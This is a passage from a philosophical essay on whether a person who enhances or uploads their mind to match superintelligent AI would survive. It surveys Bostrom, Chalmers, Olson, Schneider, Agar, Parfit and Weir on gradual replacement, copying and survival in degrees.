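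Bostrom uses the comparison with growing up against the philosopher Walter Glannon, who argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years because memories and plans do not extend that far. Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects lasting hundreds of years, that old people often remember their early adulthood quite well, and that better memory would fill any remaining gaps. He adds that small children make no plans for decades ahead and adults don't remember what being a small child was like, so by Glannon's reasoning it would be undesirable for children to grow up.

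This works well as an answer to Glannon but is less secure as a defence of parity. Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone who greatly exceeds the human maximum in at least one general capacity, so a very long healthy life would be enough. He grants that identity is less clear-cut when the enhancement is cognitive or emotional. On Chalmers's comparison, reaching parity is like going from mouse to human, and it is not obvious that anyone changes that much between infancy and adulthood. If parity is the more profound change, a standard generous enough to let the infant survive may not let Hugo survive.

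The strict standard raises a different problem. Adults judge growing up to be an improvement by adult values, and the six-year-old who wanted to live on sweets and never leave home cannot object. This hardly matters for the child, who had few settled commitments to lose, but Hugo may have a marriage, a religion and promises to keep. Bostrom allows that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to do it. He regards this as a special case, though, and expects people to be able to honour most of their commitments afterwards.

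### Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom does not think that just any gradual change preserves the person. He imagines Joe Bloggs slowly turning into the composer Joseph Haydn, and doubts that Bloggs would survive, since he would have to lose all his memories, his goals and his entire personality. Someone becoming posthuman could keep these things. According to Bostrom, the case for survival is strongest when a change meets seven conditions:

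- (a) It adds new abilities or strengthens old ones, and sacrifices none.
- (b) It happens gradually, over an extended period.
- (c) The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- (d) The new abilities do not prevent the person from using the old ones from time to time.
- (e) The person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires and dispositions.
- (f) They keep many of their relationships and social ties.
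- (g) The change fits the story of their life and their idea of who they are.

These conditions strengthen the case, but Bostrom says that enough of someone's identity could survive a change that does not meet them all. He also says that nobody should hold technology to a stricter standard than they apply to emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

Only condition (b) concerns gradualness. Conditions (a), (d) and (e) require the kind of protection that stops Hugo's losses from continuing, and they distinguish him from Bloggs. Ana, whose yearly enhancements left her indifferent to her family and her faith, easily meets (b) but does badly on (e) and (f). Bostrom's list therefore treats some of a person's values as helping to keep that person in existence. This is stricter than plain continuity, under which Ana survives, and so does Bloggs if he becomes Haydn in small enough steps.

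The free choice in condition (c) offers less protection the longer the process lasts. At month 200, the person who freely chooses the next upgrade has 13% of the traits of the man who chose the first. The original Hugo might have approved of the first fifty steps but been appalled by the last fifty, and nobody consults him about those when they come up.

Condition (g) is close to what philosophers call the narrative view. According to Turner and Schneider, people who hold this view agree that identity requires psychological connections, but think a person must also be able to tell a unifying story about their own life. They worry that a device which writes the story for its user might weaken this kind of identity even while it strengthens memory. A much cleverer Hugo would have the opposite problem, because he could probably find a story to fit whatever he had become, and having one would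 be weak evidence of how much he had changed.

### Whether small steps add up

Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, and Dave's hundred months of gradual replacement look like another example. A critic can say that Dave survives each month to a large degree but the whole series only to a small one, so the process slowly kills him. Chalmers replies that it is unclear why anyone should believe this rather than that Dave exists throughout. He adds that if gradual replacement did kill people, the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might be killing everyone.

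Wiley and Koene have a neater reply. The puzzle about the heap starts from the agreed fact that a heap and a single grain are different. Whether the original Dave and the silicon Dave are different people is still in dispute, so there is no paradox to solve.

This is convincing about Dave, who has all his traits at the end, but Hugo at the end differs from Hugo at the start in almost everything except their shared history. Weber notes in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that a chain of small, irrelevant differences may add up to a relevant one. Whether it does so for Hugo depends on which relation keeps a person in existence. If it is connectedness, he is 99% preserved each month, and over many months those percentages multiply to very little. If it is continuity, which either holds or fails at each step, he remains the same person because it holds at every step.

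Continuity seems the better account of what makes someone the same person, because people do outlive their memories and their youthful opinions. Reid's general was once the boy whose flogging he has forgotten. But if continuity is enough, Hugo's survival isn't evidence that anything he cared about has survived, because he could be the same man and still vote to abolish everything he once loved.

### Whether speed matters

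The hundred months over which Dave's brain is replaced are arbitrary. Chalmers sees no difference in principle between replacing it over years, hours or minutes, and once the process takes only seconds, he wonders why replacing the whole brain in an instant should be any different. He leaves that last step open because a critic may say that the intermediate stages are vital to preserving identity.

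Wiley and Koene compare procedures that would produce atom-for-atom identical artificial brains at different speeds. If a slow procedure preserves the person and an instant one kills him, then either there is an exact speed at which he starts to die, or intermediate speeds produce someone who is part him and part someone new. They find both ideas baseless and conclude that speed makes no difference. They argue that distance makes no difference either, because even a chip placed right beside a neuron sits tens of microns from it, and a brain built across the room is only farther away. Gradual replacement and the scanning of a dead brain must therefore either both preserve the person or both fail to. This is awkward for anyone who chose the gradual method because it felt safer, since the argument equally supports the view that both methods are fatal.

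Weber resists this by arguing that slowness is a sign that the old parts mostly cause what happens next, and that new parts have time to become part of the whole before more arrive. A tree survives having its cells replaced one by one, but if all of them were destroyed and replaced in an instant, the result would be a new tree. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle in. After ten units, 97 of the working parts are settled if one is replaced per unit, 85 if five are, and 70 if ten are. If all 100 are replaced at once, none are settled. Weber accepts that this leaves borderline cases, in which it may be indeterminate whether someone has survived, but thinks it would be surprising if people lacked the vagueness found almost everywhere else in nature.

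If Weber is right, the pace of change matters only relative to how quickly the person absorbs it. Weber has hardware in mind, but the idea also applies to upgrades. Hugo needs time to use a new ability, see what it does to his plans and affections, and have it removed if he dislikes the result. If he reversed half of the alterations, he would be down to half of his original traits after about 138 months instead of 69. Spacing the upgrades out to 1% a year without reviewing them would only delay that point to 69 years.

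A long period of review could take very little clock time for someone who has moved to silicon. A mind running a million times faster than a brain would live through a hundred months in under five minutes. Hugo could consider every upgrade without hurrying, and his wife, who runs at ordinary speed, would see him finish within minutes.

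## The view that matching AI would end the original person

Hugo's wife may doubt that the being who greets her a few minutes later is her husband. Several philosophers would share her doubt, for different reasons. These include that her husband was a living animal and this being is not, that chips may not support consciousness, that copying a mind never moves it, and that nobody could change so much and still be Hugo. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the rest, and different reasons rule out different routes to parity.

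### People as organisms

Animalism is the view that each person is a biological organism. A common argument for it is short:

1. A human animal is sitting in Dave's chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. Dave is the only one thinking in that chair.
4. So Dave is the animal.

Anyone who denies premise 2 must hold that something else in the chair, such as a soul, does the thinking, and must explain whether other animals, such as dolphins, also need one to think.

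If a person is an animal, scanning their brain cannot turn them into a program. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson argues that a material thing can replace all its matter over time but not all at once, so nobody can move a shoe or a dog by sending information about it. After the scan, the organism is still on the table, whether healthy, damaged or dead. Olson argues that the same holds if people are brains, since a brain is a lump of tissue and scanning leaves it where it was.

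Olson's rule about matter does not imply that Dave dies during his hundred months of gradual replacement, because most of his material carries over from each month to the next. Animalism might not imply it either. An animal can live with a pacemaker, so it could presumably live with an artificial cortex as long as its body went on breathing, digesting and repairing itself. Some philosophers think an animal lives exactly as long as its brainstem works, though Belshaw disputes this in *Animals, Identity and Persistence*. If those philosophers are right, Dave may die in the month when engineers replace his brainstem, but the engineers could leave it in place. He would then be a living human organism with a silicon cortex, and animalism would give no reason to think he had ceased to exist, even if he had lost all his memories.

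The reverse case is harder for animalists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates and people try to survive by gradually replacing everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with nonbiological parts. An animalist has to say that these people have died, because so little of the organism's internal organisation remains. Most people would probably say they had survived, just as many think that a person whose brain is moved to a new body goes with it. These reactions suggest that people identify themselves with their minds. They don't refute animalism, but they make it a weak reason to refuse a procedure that would keep the mind intact.

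Biological views are also in the minority among philosophers. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 17% leaned towards a biological view of identity and 34% towards a psychological one. The survey included a question about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. Of those with a biological view, 70% called this death and 12% called it survival, while 22% of those with a psychological view also called it death. Rejecting a biological view therefore doesn't settle whether a copied mind is the same person. The survey didn't cover uploading, which changes the kind of matter as well.

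### Whether chips would end a mind

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider raises two worries about merging with AI. One is that microchips might not support consciousness. If they don't, someone who replaced the relevant parts of their brain with chips would end their life as a conscious being, though their body might go on talking as before. Schneider leaves open whether chips can be conscious. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Artificial You*, the book in which she develops these arguments, she thinks only tests can settle the question.

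In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider imagines a shop in 2040 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If chips can't support consciousness, the customer would die. Schneider adds that consciousness might then limit human enhancement but not AI. In that case, the most intelligent beings on Earth would have no experiences, and people might be able to match their intelligence only by giving up consciousness.

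Functionalists reply that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers grants that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons, and he sees no difference between the two that would favour neurons. He thinks that simulating consciousness would produce real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. His argument that experience would not fade during gradual replacement supports the same conclusion.

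This makes it more likely than not that the chips would be conscious. But someone who is 90% sure of that and goes ahead would still be taking a one in ten chance of losing all experience, which is a good reason to wait if waiting has few drawbacks.

Schneider also worries that, even if chips are conscious, the person who remains after enough enhancement may be someone else. Nobody might notice, because the successor would have the original's memories and would sincerely report having survived. Many transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, share Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. Schneider argues that they should therefore worry about changing the pattern. Chalmers would answer that psychological continuity is enough for survival, however much the pattern changes.

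Schneider considers adding to the pattern view a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, which would rule out surviving an upload by scan. The Philosophers' Magazine objects that this still draws no principled line between fatal changes and the small enhancements that people presumably survive. The objection is fair, because a warning against too much change helps little if people can't tell how much is too much, but large changes aren't safe just because there is no sharp line.

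Schneider herself would stick to slow, biological enhancements, though she says that after hundreds of years she might choose a bigger change even if it ended her. If a brain tumour left her a month to live, she might try some chips right away. This approach seems sensible for anyone unsure which theory of identity is true, since a dying person has much less to lose by guessing wrong.

### BioDave and DigiDave

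Schneider illustrates the problem of copying with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He signs over his possessions and legal identity to the android, and the original is to spend the rest of his life in a colony on the moon. Jake expects to wake up as the android. Instead he climbs out of the scanner, still ill, and realises that the cure has gone to someone else. Schneider thinks the man on the moon is the real Jake. If so, the android has Jake's standing without being Jake. In Chalmers's example, by contrast, the original, BioDave, naturally keeps Dave's house.

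Chalmers turns the case of BioDave and his upload, DigiDave, into an argument about scans that destroy the brain:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Premise 2 is plausible because DigiDave is created in the same way in both cases. It is hard to see how killing the man on the table could turn the program in the computer into him.

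On closest-continuer theories, premise 2 is false because a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. BioDave is the closest continuer while he lives, but if the scan destroys him, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer and is therefore Dave.

This view matches what many people want to say, but it makes survival depend on events elsewhere. Suppose DigiDave, a digital copy of Dave, starts up at noon, and a technician in the next room is due to destroy Dave's sedated body at the same moment. If she does, DigiDave is Dave, a fifty-year-old man with a wife and a mortgage. If she doesn't, DigiDave is a new person with false memories, even though nothing about DigiDave himself is different.

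Two equally good uploads raise a further problem. If the scan destroys Dave and the company runs a second copy as a backup, neither copy is the closest, so Dave is dead, although either one alone would have been him. Olson asks why a second procedure that has no effect on the first should make the first fatal. He also asks why having the original body should decide which of two candidates is Dave, if a sole candidate can be Dave without it.

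These are serious objections to closest-continuer theory as an account of survival, but the theory works better as a rule for dividing property. A court deciding which of two people gets a house has to compare their claims, and few people would find it strange that one person's chances depend on who else has a claim.

Another response is to reject premise 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave lives. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to being Dave, so the two would have to be the same person, even though one may be swimming while the other is bored.

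Olson describes a way around this. On some views, a person extends through time as a railway line extends over land. Two lines can share a stretch of track and then separate, and BioDave and DigiDave could likewise be two people who shared Dave's early life. DigiDave would then have Dave's past as fully as BioDave does.

Olson doubts that this gives anyone a reason to upload. He imagines kidnappers who will scan him without harming him, then torture either him or the upload. They let him choose which beforehand. Even if he were completely selfish, he would have them torture the upload. If uploading preserved what people care about in their own survival, he should be indifferent. He admits that he may be wrong about where his interests lie. Most people would probably choose as he does, though nobody has ever faced such a choice.

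Chalmers thinks the best reply for someone who favours uploading is to treat it as fission, in which one person divides into two. On this view, Dave would be identical to neither of his successors but would survive as both, and survival, rather than identity, would be what matters. BioDave would then have no obvious reason to keep the whole house.

None of this applies in the same way to gradual replacement, because that process leaves no BioDave who could also claim to be the original person. Olson agrees that a rival would be much harder to construct in that case.

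### Agar's case for staying human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar is concerned less with what a mind is made of than with how far it changes. His *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) centres on the distinction between radical enhancement, which he rejects, and moderate enhancement, which he supports. Moderate enhancement raises abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans (quoted in Blackford, *Destiny and Desire*, 2021).

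According to the publisher's summary, Agar's *Humanity's End* warns that drastic ways of enhancing the mind could kill people, and that very long lives could rob them of experiences of great value. Someone could survive and still lose those experiences.

*From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016) describes Agar's view that radically enhanced people would lose interest in their marriages and causes, much as adults lose interest in what they loved as children. In Agar's example, ten-year-old Johnny loves model aeroplanes and has a crush on Mandy, who loves them too. Thirty years later, he has probably lost interest in both. Similarly, adults can stack blocks better than children, but they don't want to. Agar compares a great gain in intelligence to Alzheimer's disease, since either could cut people off from whatever they love. He also thinks parents would hate to remain forever at the "da-da"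 stage in the eyes of an enhanced child.

An obvious objection is that children are right to grow up, even though their values change when they do. The philosopher Mark Walker asked Agar about a pill that would stop a child's development at ten. If people's present values deserve as much protection as Agar claims, it seems that the child should take it. Agar replies that children know childhood is a stage on the way to the life their parents lead, whereas adults don't see adulthood as a stage on the way to anything. This is true today, but it might stop being true once enough adults had enhanced themselves beyond ordinary human abilities.

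Falao mainly objects that Agar's argument is circular. On Falao's reading, Agar argues that people should stay human because they are human now and radical enhancement would take away experiences that humans value. A posthuman could use the same reasoning to defend posthuman life. Humanity's ancestors presumably lost experiences they valued as they evolved, and few people regret the loss.

The charge of circularity works against Agar's claim that values belong to a species. Blackford also thinks this claim adds little to Agar's case, since humans don't necessarily value remaining human and may even resent human limits. But Agar doesn't need it, because he also holds that people should judge enhancement by the values they have when they choose. A man who loves his wife has a reason not to become someone who finds her dull, whatever species he would belong to. That argument isn't circular,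 but it depends on the prediction that enhancement would make him find her dull.

Even if matching AI would change a person, they might welcome some of the changes. Blackford points out that people who have children or train as doctors expect their values to shift, and often want them to. These people have some idea what to expect because they have met parents and doctors, but nobody has met a radically enhanced person. Blackford therefore recommends moderate steps, with time to assess the results after each.

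Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, turns this sort of caution into a programme. Each generation would receive a moderate enhancement, until the latest one was radically enhanced by the standards of the first. No individual would experience a radical change, for three reasons:

- Every new enhancement has to be moderate compared with that person's own starting point.
- Doctors measure the starting point at the age of two or later.
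- Some enhancements have to come before birth or in early childhood, when people have few settled values to lose and form no lasting memories.

If the only available next step were a radical enhancement, society would have to stop enhancing. Brennan makes an exception for individuals who have fallen behind and want to catch up. They could choose a radical enhancement after the kind of assessment that precedes voluntary euthanasia, because Brennan accepts that the enhancement might amount to psychological death.

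Agar might accept much of this. According to Falao, Agar doesn't object to great changes in the species if they are spread over many generations, because people could still relate to their children and their former selves.

The proposal answers Agar, but it would disappoint anyone who hopes to reach parity in person. Even if each generation thought twice as fast as the last, which is more than a moderate enhancement, a millionfold increase would take 20 generations, or about 500 years. Living neurons probably could not work that fast, and Brennan counts uploading as radical rather than moderate enhancement. If the programme succeeded, distant descendants would match AI long after everyone who started it had died. Brennan concedes that these descendants might feel little connection with unenhanced people, much as people today take less interest in *Homo erectus* than in their own species.

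### Whether humanity would have ended

If everyone uploaded and no human organism were left, whether humanity had ended would depend partly on what people were to begin with. Sauchelli argues that writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, often leave this unclear. Some say that evolution into a new species need not be a catastrophe, so Sauchelli considers a wider definition, on which humanity includes *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms suitably related to it. Universal uploading would still count as extinction under this definition, because it would leave no such organisms.

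People who expect to survive as uploads can't consistently accept this. If they are right, they could exist without being organisms, so they would not necessarily end if every human organism disappeared. Their view also implies new ways to go extinct. If people last only as long as their chains of memory do, an enhancement that broke those chains in everyone would wipe out humanity without harming anyone's body.

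Sauchelli also asks whether an AI could be one of us. If people are essentially minds and functionalism is true, an AI with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity might count. A world with only such AI systems would still contain some of us, though it could be terrible if they had killed everyone else. Sauchelli is not convinced that the laws of nature allow the relevant kind of consciousness in digital form, and so doubts that this could happen.

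If people were never essentially human organisms, humanity could survive the loss of all human organisms, but only if the remaining minds were of the right kind. Even then, those minds might be new individuals. Humanity could therefore continue in a broad sense after everyone who had agreed on how to share out the future was dead, just as a family can outlive every member who was alive when it bought its house.

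### Which routes would be fatal

The table shows what each premise, taken alone, implies for someone who tries to reach parity. It covers only whether the person survives, so it leaves out Agar's claim that a survivor could lose everything they valued.

| If this is true | AI outside the head | Implants or added tissue | Gradual replacement of the brain | Scanning and uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
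| People are organisms | Survives | Survives | Disputed | Dies |
| A material thing can't change all its matter at once | Survives | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| Chips can't be conscious | Survives | Survives if living tissue still supports consciousness | Dies | Dies |
| A copy is never the original | Survives | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| Too much mental change ends a person | Survives | Dies if parity requires that much change | Dies if parity requires that much change | Dies if parity requires that much change |

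Only the premise about mental change could imply that every way of raising one's own mind to the level of superintelligent AI ends the original person. It applies to living tissue as much as to silicon, and changing slowly would not save the person if the total change is what counts. Gita would survive because she leaves the thinking to her machine, but she may not have reached parity.

The other premises all leave some way to enhance the mind itself. An animalist could accept an artificial cortex in a living body, and someone who objects only to copying could have the whole brain replaced gradually. But people who think chips can't be conscious would have to keep their conscious thinking in living tissue, where it could go no faster than neurons allow.

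## The view that survival comes in degrees

Each of these premises implies that the person either survives or dies. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that in some cases the question of whether a person survives has no answer, and that people care too much about getting one. The book has influenced the modern debate about personal identity more than any other work.

Parfit compares people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. If the rules don't cover the case, there may be no answer to whether they have revived the old club or founded a new one just like it, even though everyone knows who met, when they met and what they did. Parfit calls a question like this empty. He thinks a person's continued existence also consists in more basic facts: a brain and body that go on working, and memories, intentions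 and traits that link one time to another. Most people believe that identity is a further fact, which holds completely or not at all. Parfit argues that this could be true only if people were something like souls, and he sees no good evidence that they are.

### Greta Garbo and the divided brain

Parfit imagines a range of operations on himself. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells, and he wakes up with a liking for acting and a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life. In each later case they replace more cells, and the person who wakes is less like Parfit and more like Garbo at thirty. In the last case, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of her from new matter.

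The woman in the last case is clearly not Parfit. Anyone who thinks there is always an answer to whether he survives must therefore believe that, somewhere in the range, a few extra cells make the difference between his waking up and his death, although no experiment could show where. Parfit finds it more plausible that the question is empty in the middle cases. Chalmers could say that Dave, whose chips perfectly duplicate his neurons, survives to the end of the series, but Parfit clearly does not survive being turned into Garbo.

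Parfit concludes from another case that identity isn't what matters, even where the question of identity has an answer. He is one of three identical triplets, and his body is dying. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each of his brothers, whose own brains are beyond repair. Parfit assumes that each half could carry his whole mental life. People have survived with only one working half, so he would survive if one transplant worked and the other failed. If both work, two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two different people, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither. But he asks how a "double success" could be a failure, when his relation to each of them is the same one that would have counted as survival if the other transplant had failed.

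Parfit expresses personal identity as a formula, PI = R + U. R is Relation R, his name for psychological connectedness and continuity, and U is uniqueness, which means that R joins a person to only one later person. Whether R is unique depends on what happens to somebody else, so Parfit argues that uniqueness can't add much to the value of R. It may add a little, because if he divided into two people, both would want to write the book he had planned, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. But he compares someone who fears division as much as death to someone who thinks that taking a drug to double their lifespan would be death.

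Identity and direct links can therefore each exist without the other. The table shows how Parfit's view applies to his own cases and to Hugo, whose monthly upgrades each change 1% of his traits. In the table, identity means unbranching psychological continuity.

| Case | Same person? | Direct links that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit after a night's sleep | Yes | Nearly all |
| Parfit after division | No | Nearly all, in each of two people |
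| Parfit halfway to Garbo | No answer | About half |
| Hugo after 229 upgrades | Yes | About 10% |
| The replica of Garbo | No | None |

### How much of a person remains

Hugo survives by this standard, but on Parfit's view he may still have reason to worry. Suppose someone will soon remember nothing that happened before yesterday. Their memory would still be continuous from day to day, but most people would deeply regret the loss. The same goes for someone who gradually stops loving all their friends. Parfit concludes that direct links matter as well as chains of links, and he knows of no argument that either matters more.

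Parfit also imagines people who never die but whose memories, characters and plans last only about 500 years. One of them could truthfully say "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas" while remembering nothing of the trip and sharing none of the explorer's traits or aims. Parfit suggests that such people would do better to talk about their past and future selves, and to say that a past self made the trip. He thinks it is often natural to talk this way about ordinary lives too, after a great change of character or beliefs.

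On this view, someone considering parity would ask how much of what they care about in survival would remain, rather than "Is it still me?" For Parfit, the answer depends on how many links there would be to the later person and how good or bad the earlier person considers the later one's features. If hypnosis removed his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, he would lose many links and be glad of it. But if only socialism and Wagner's music gave his life meaning, and he merged with a conservative who hated Wagner, the resulting person would be a tone-deaf floating voter. Parfit says this could be nearly as bad as death.

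Two people could reach parity with equally few links to their old selves and fare very differently. Suppose Ines and Jakob each keep 40% of their traits. Ines loses her phobias, her temper and her habit of giving up on hard problems. Jakob loses his love for his children and his sense of humour. Their cases would be equivalent if only the number of links mattered, but on Parfit's view Ines may have gained more than she lost, while Jakob has good reason to dread the procedure.

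Parfit also thinks it can be rational to care less about one's own future as the links weaken. If Hugo's concern shrank in proportion to his remaining traits, he would care about a day of pain at month 229 only a tenth as much as about a day of pain now, and would accept nine days then to avoid one today. Parfit gives no such formula, and he admits that his theory still has to explain when a discount becomes too steep. But he compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves, and argues that it is wrong to do to a future self what it would be wrong to do to someone else. On this view, Hugo might not be irrational to pay for his upgrades with a loan that his distant successor would have to work off over decades of misery, but it would be wrong of him to do so.

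### The young Russian's promise

In Parfit's best-known example of successive selves, a young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only "his corrupted later self".

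In middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document. People can normally release others from promises made to them, and he is thinking clearly, unlike an addict with a craving. Yet Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that she has not been released. She made the promise to the young man she loved, and only he could release her from it, but he is, in a sense, gone. His changed values have made him a different party to the promise, although he has the same name and the law still requires only her signature.

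The example is persuasive partly because the young man's ideals are generous. Suppose he had instead hated a religious minority and signed his estates over to a campaign against it. Few people would want his wife to hold his kinder later self to that plan. Their reactions seem to depend on which self has the better values as well as which self received the promise. Letting people declare any trait essential to them is also risky, because a confident twenty-year-old could use such declarations to control the next sixty years of his life.

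A promise can more easily allow for changes in the person who receives it than in the person who makes it. Parfit notes that someone can promise to help "you, and all of your later selves", and this promise holds however much the recipient changes. It is less clear that people can bind their own later selves, because arguably they can commit only the self who is speaking. If the other parties to a treaty promised Hugo a share of the future in these terms, his upgrades would not weaken his claim to it. But his own promises to them might weaken, because Parfit finds it plausible that commitments lose strength as the links between earlier and later selves do. The others would therefore have good reason to ask for something like the Russian's document, which takes effect whatever the later self wants.

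### Weir's dilemma

Parfit's view seems to help people who want to become posthuman, because it removes the further fact that an upload might lack. Ralph Stefan Weir argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that it also removes their main reason for wanting to. His argument has five steps:

1. People want to become posthuman so that they can escape death and live far better lives. This assumes that their own future existence matters a great deal.
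2. They think it is possible because they take identity to consist in a pattern of links, which uploading or neuron replacement would preserve.
3. If identity consists only in such links, then by Parfit's argument it is not what matters.
4. If identity is a further fact, it may matter as much as people suppose, but preserving the pattern gives no assurance that the person survives.
5. So the reason for wanting to become posthuman and the reason for thinking it possible depend on incompatible views of identity.

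Weir calls this a "philosophical bait-and-switch". The argument depends mostly on step 3, which he supports with two of Parfit's points. The first is that when half of someone's brain becomes silicon, people have to decide how much continuity to require before they call the patient the same person. That decision is partly arbitrary, so nothing important can depend on it. The second is that if one upload is as good as ordinary survival, making another can't turn the outcome into a death.

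According to Weir, the philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks this reasoning reaches the wrong conclusion. Suppose someone loves cubes but doesn't care whether things have six sides or square faces. If they learn that cubes simply are six-sided solids with square faces, they should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, people who learn that identity is unbranching continuity should start to value unbranching continuity.

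Weir answers with a different example, in which someone treasures amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness, then discovers that it is ordinary quartz with a violet colour. They could reasonably value it less. Weir thinks identity is like this, because Parfit's theory revises what people thought identity was rather than merely spelling it out. Sosa also has to accept that a second upload would be a disaster, which Weir finds very odd.

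Mark Johnston avoids that result. He agrees with Sosa that identity matters in normal cases, but he thinks someone about to divide could reasonably extend their self-concern to both resulting people, even though neither would be them. He regards this as a sensible response to a bizarre case that may never arise, not a reason to stop caring about identity elsewhere. Weir objects that people who hope to upload are planning for exactly such cases. An adviser who followed Johnston would have to tell a customer that making several uploads would end the customer's existence, and that this was no great drawback. Weir's objection is a good one where copies are involved, but it has less force against gradual replacement, which produces only one successor.

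David Lewis tries to show that caring about the links is the same as caring about one's own survival. On his theory, as on the railway-line view of BioDave and DigiDave, two people shared a body before a double upload, and each then survives on a different computer. But if a technician destroys the second computer, the person who was living on it dies, even though someone with all the right links to that person's past lives on in the first. Having the links is therefore different from surviving. Lewis conceded this, and admitted that his theory has to draw a more or less arbitrary line where links are weak. The objection goes back to Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, which adds that links, unlike identity, can branch and come in degrees.

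According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), Lewis holds that survival requires direct links, so a body that outlasted its links would become a different person's body. On that view, Hugo's unbroken chain would not be enough for him to survive.

Another response to the dilemma is to accept that identity is a further fact and argue that it would survive the procedure. Chalmers's case for replacing Dave's brain 1% at a time might support this response. Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced with Lego. The comparison shows that surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the last. It is weaker when applied to chips, because a brain would stop working long before it was 90% Lego, while Dave's works perfectly throughout. Weir answers that a working brain doesn't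 prove Dave has survived unless working in the same way preserves identity, which is the point in dispute.

Weir also does not expect superintelligent AI to settle the matter, because if identity is independent of every physical and psychological fact, more computing power will not help us find out where it goes. Religious believers can trust God to bring them to the next world, but people who rely on technology would need some way of tracking souls. Without one, they would be wise to change themselves as little as possible.

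People who want radical enhancement could also stop appealing to their own survival. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves survived and flourished, even if they no longer counted as the same person. Weir accepts this view as coherent but thinks it would appeal to far fewer people. He would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than leave behind digital replicas that are not him. He argues that anyone who values the links has reason to keep them as strong as possible, and should therefore prefer enhancements that are conservative about human nature.

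### Where the dilemma can be resisted

Weir's argument depends heavily on whether survival is more like the cube or the amethyst, which depends on why people value survival. The amethyst's owner wanted magic that it didn't have, and people who want to live on because they think they have indivisible souls should likewise be disappointed to learn that they don't. But Parfit thinks people mostly value, in themselves and others, whom and what they love, and their ambitions, commitments and memories. None of these requires a soul, so someone who agrees with him loses much less by giving up the further fact than Weir suggests.

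A man who will be in agony tomorrow fears that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit allows that perhaps only a further fact of identity, beyond physical and psychological continuity, could justify anticipating pain in this way. Some philosophers conclude that without such a fact, nobody has any reason for special concern about their own future, which Parfit calls the Extreme Claim. The Moderate Claim is that psychological links between a person now and later do provide such a reason. Parfit considers both claims defensible and says he has found no argument that refutes either. Someone who accepts the Moderate Claim can want a posthuman future for themselves and think it possible while relying on a single theory of identity. In *Is personal identity what matters?*, Parfit (2007) also holds that these links keep the importance people usually give to survival.

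Parfit's life had once seemed to him like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. After he changed his mind about personal identity, he cared less about his death and more about other people. This supports Weir's claim that transhumanists who follow Parfit should stop describing death as the supreme tragedy, but it doesn't show that they should stop wanting to live.

The dilemma also applies to people who do not want to become posthuman. A woman who thinks identity is only a matter of links might take heart medicine to live to ninety. She wants survival on the same terms as someone who uploads. If her wish makes sense, so does the wish to upload, provided the upload would preserve the links as well as twenty years of ordinary ageing would. Parity may well involve a much greater loss of links, but then the objection is to the size of the change.

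Philosophers don't yet seem to have published a direct reply to Weir. Before Weir wrote, Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, complained that transhumanists had not faced the case against a lasting self. Weir thinks Hughes's position is open to the same objections as Bostrom's remark, but defers a full discussion. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, agrees that psychological continuity may support hopes of radical life extension less well than enthusiasts think. Coseru blames theories that treat identity and change as incompatible, and prefers to see living things as processes that normally change. This view would make change less threatening, but it may not help people who want to leave biology behind, since Coseru finds it hard to imagine machines that generate and regulate themselves as organisms do.

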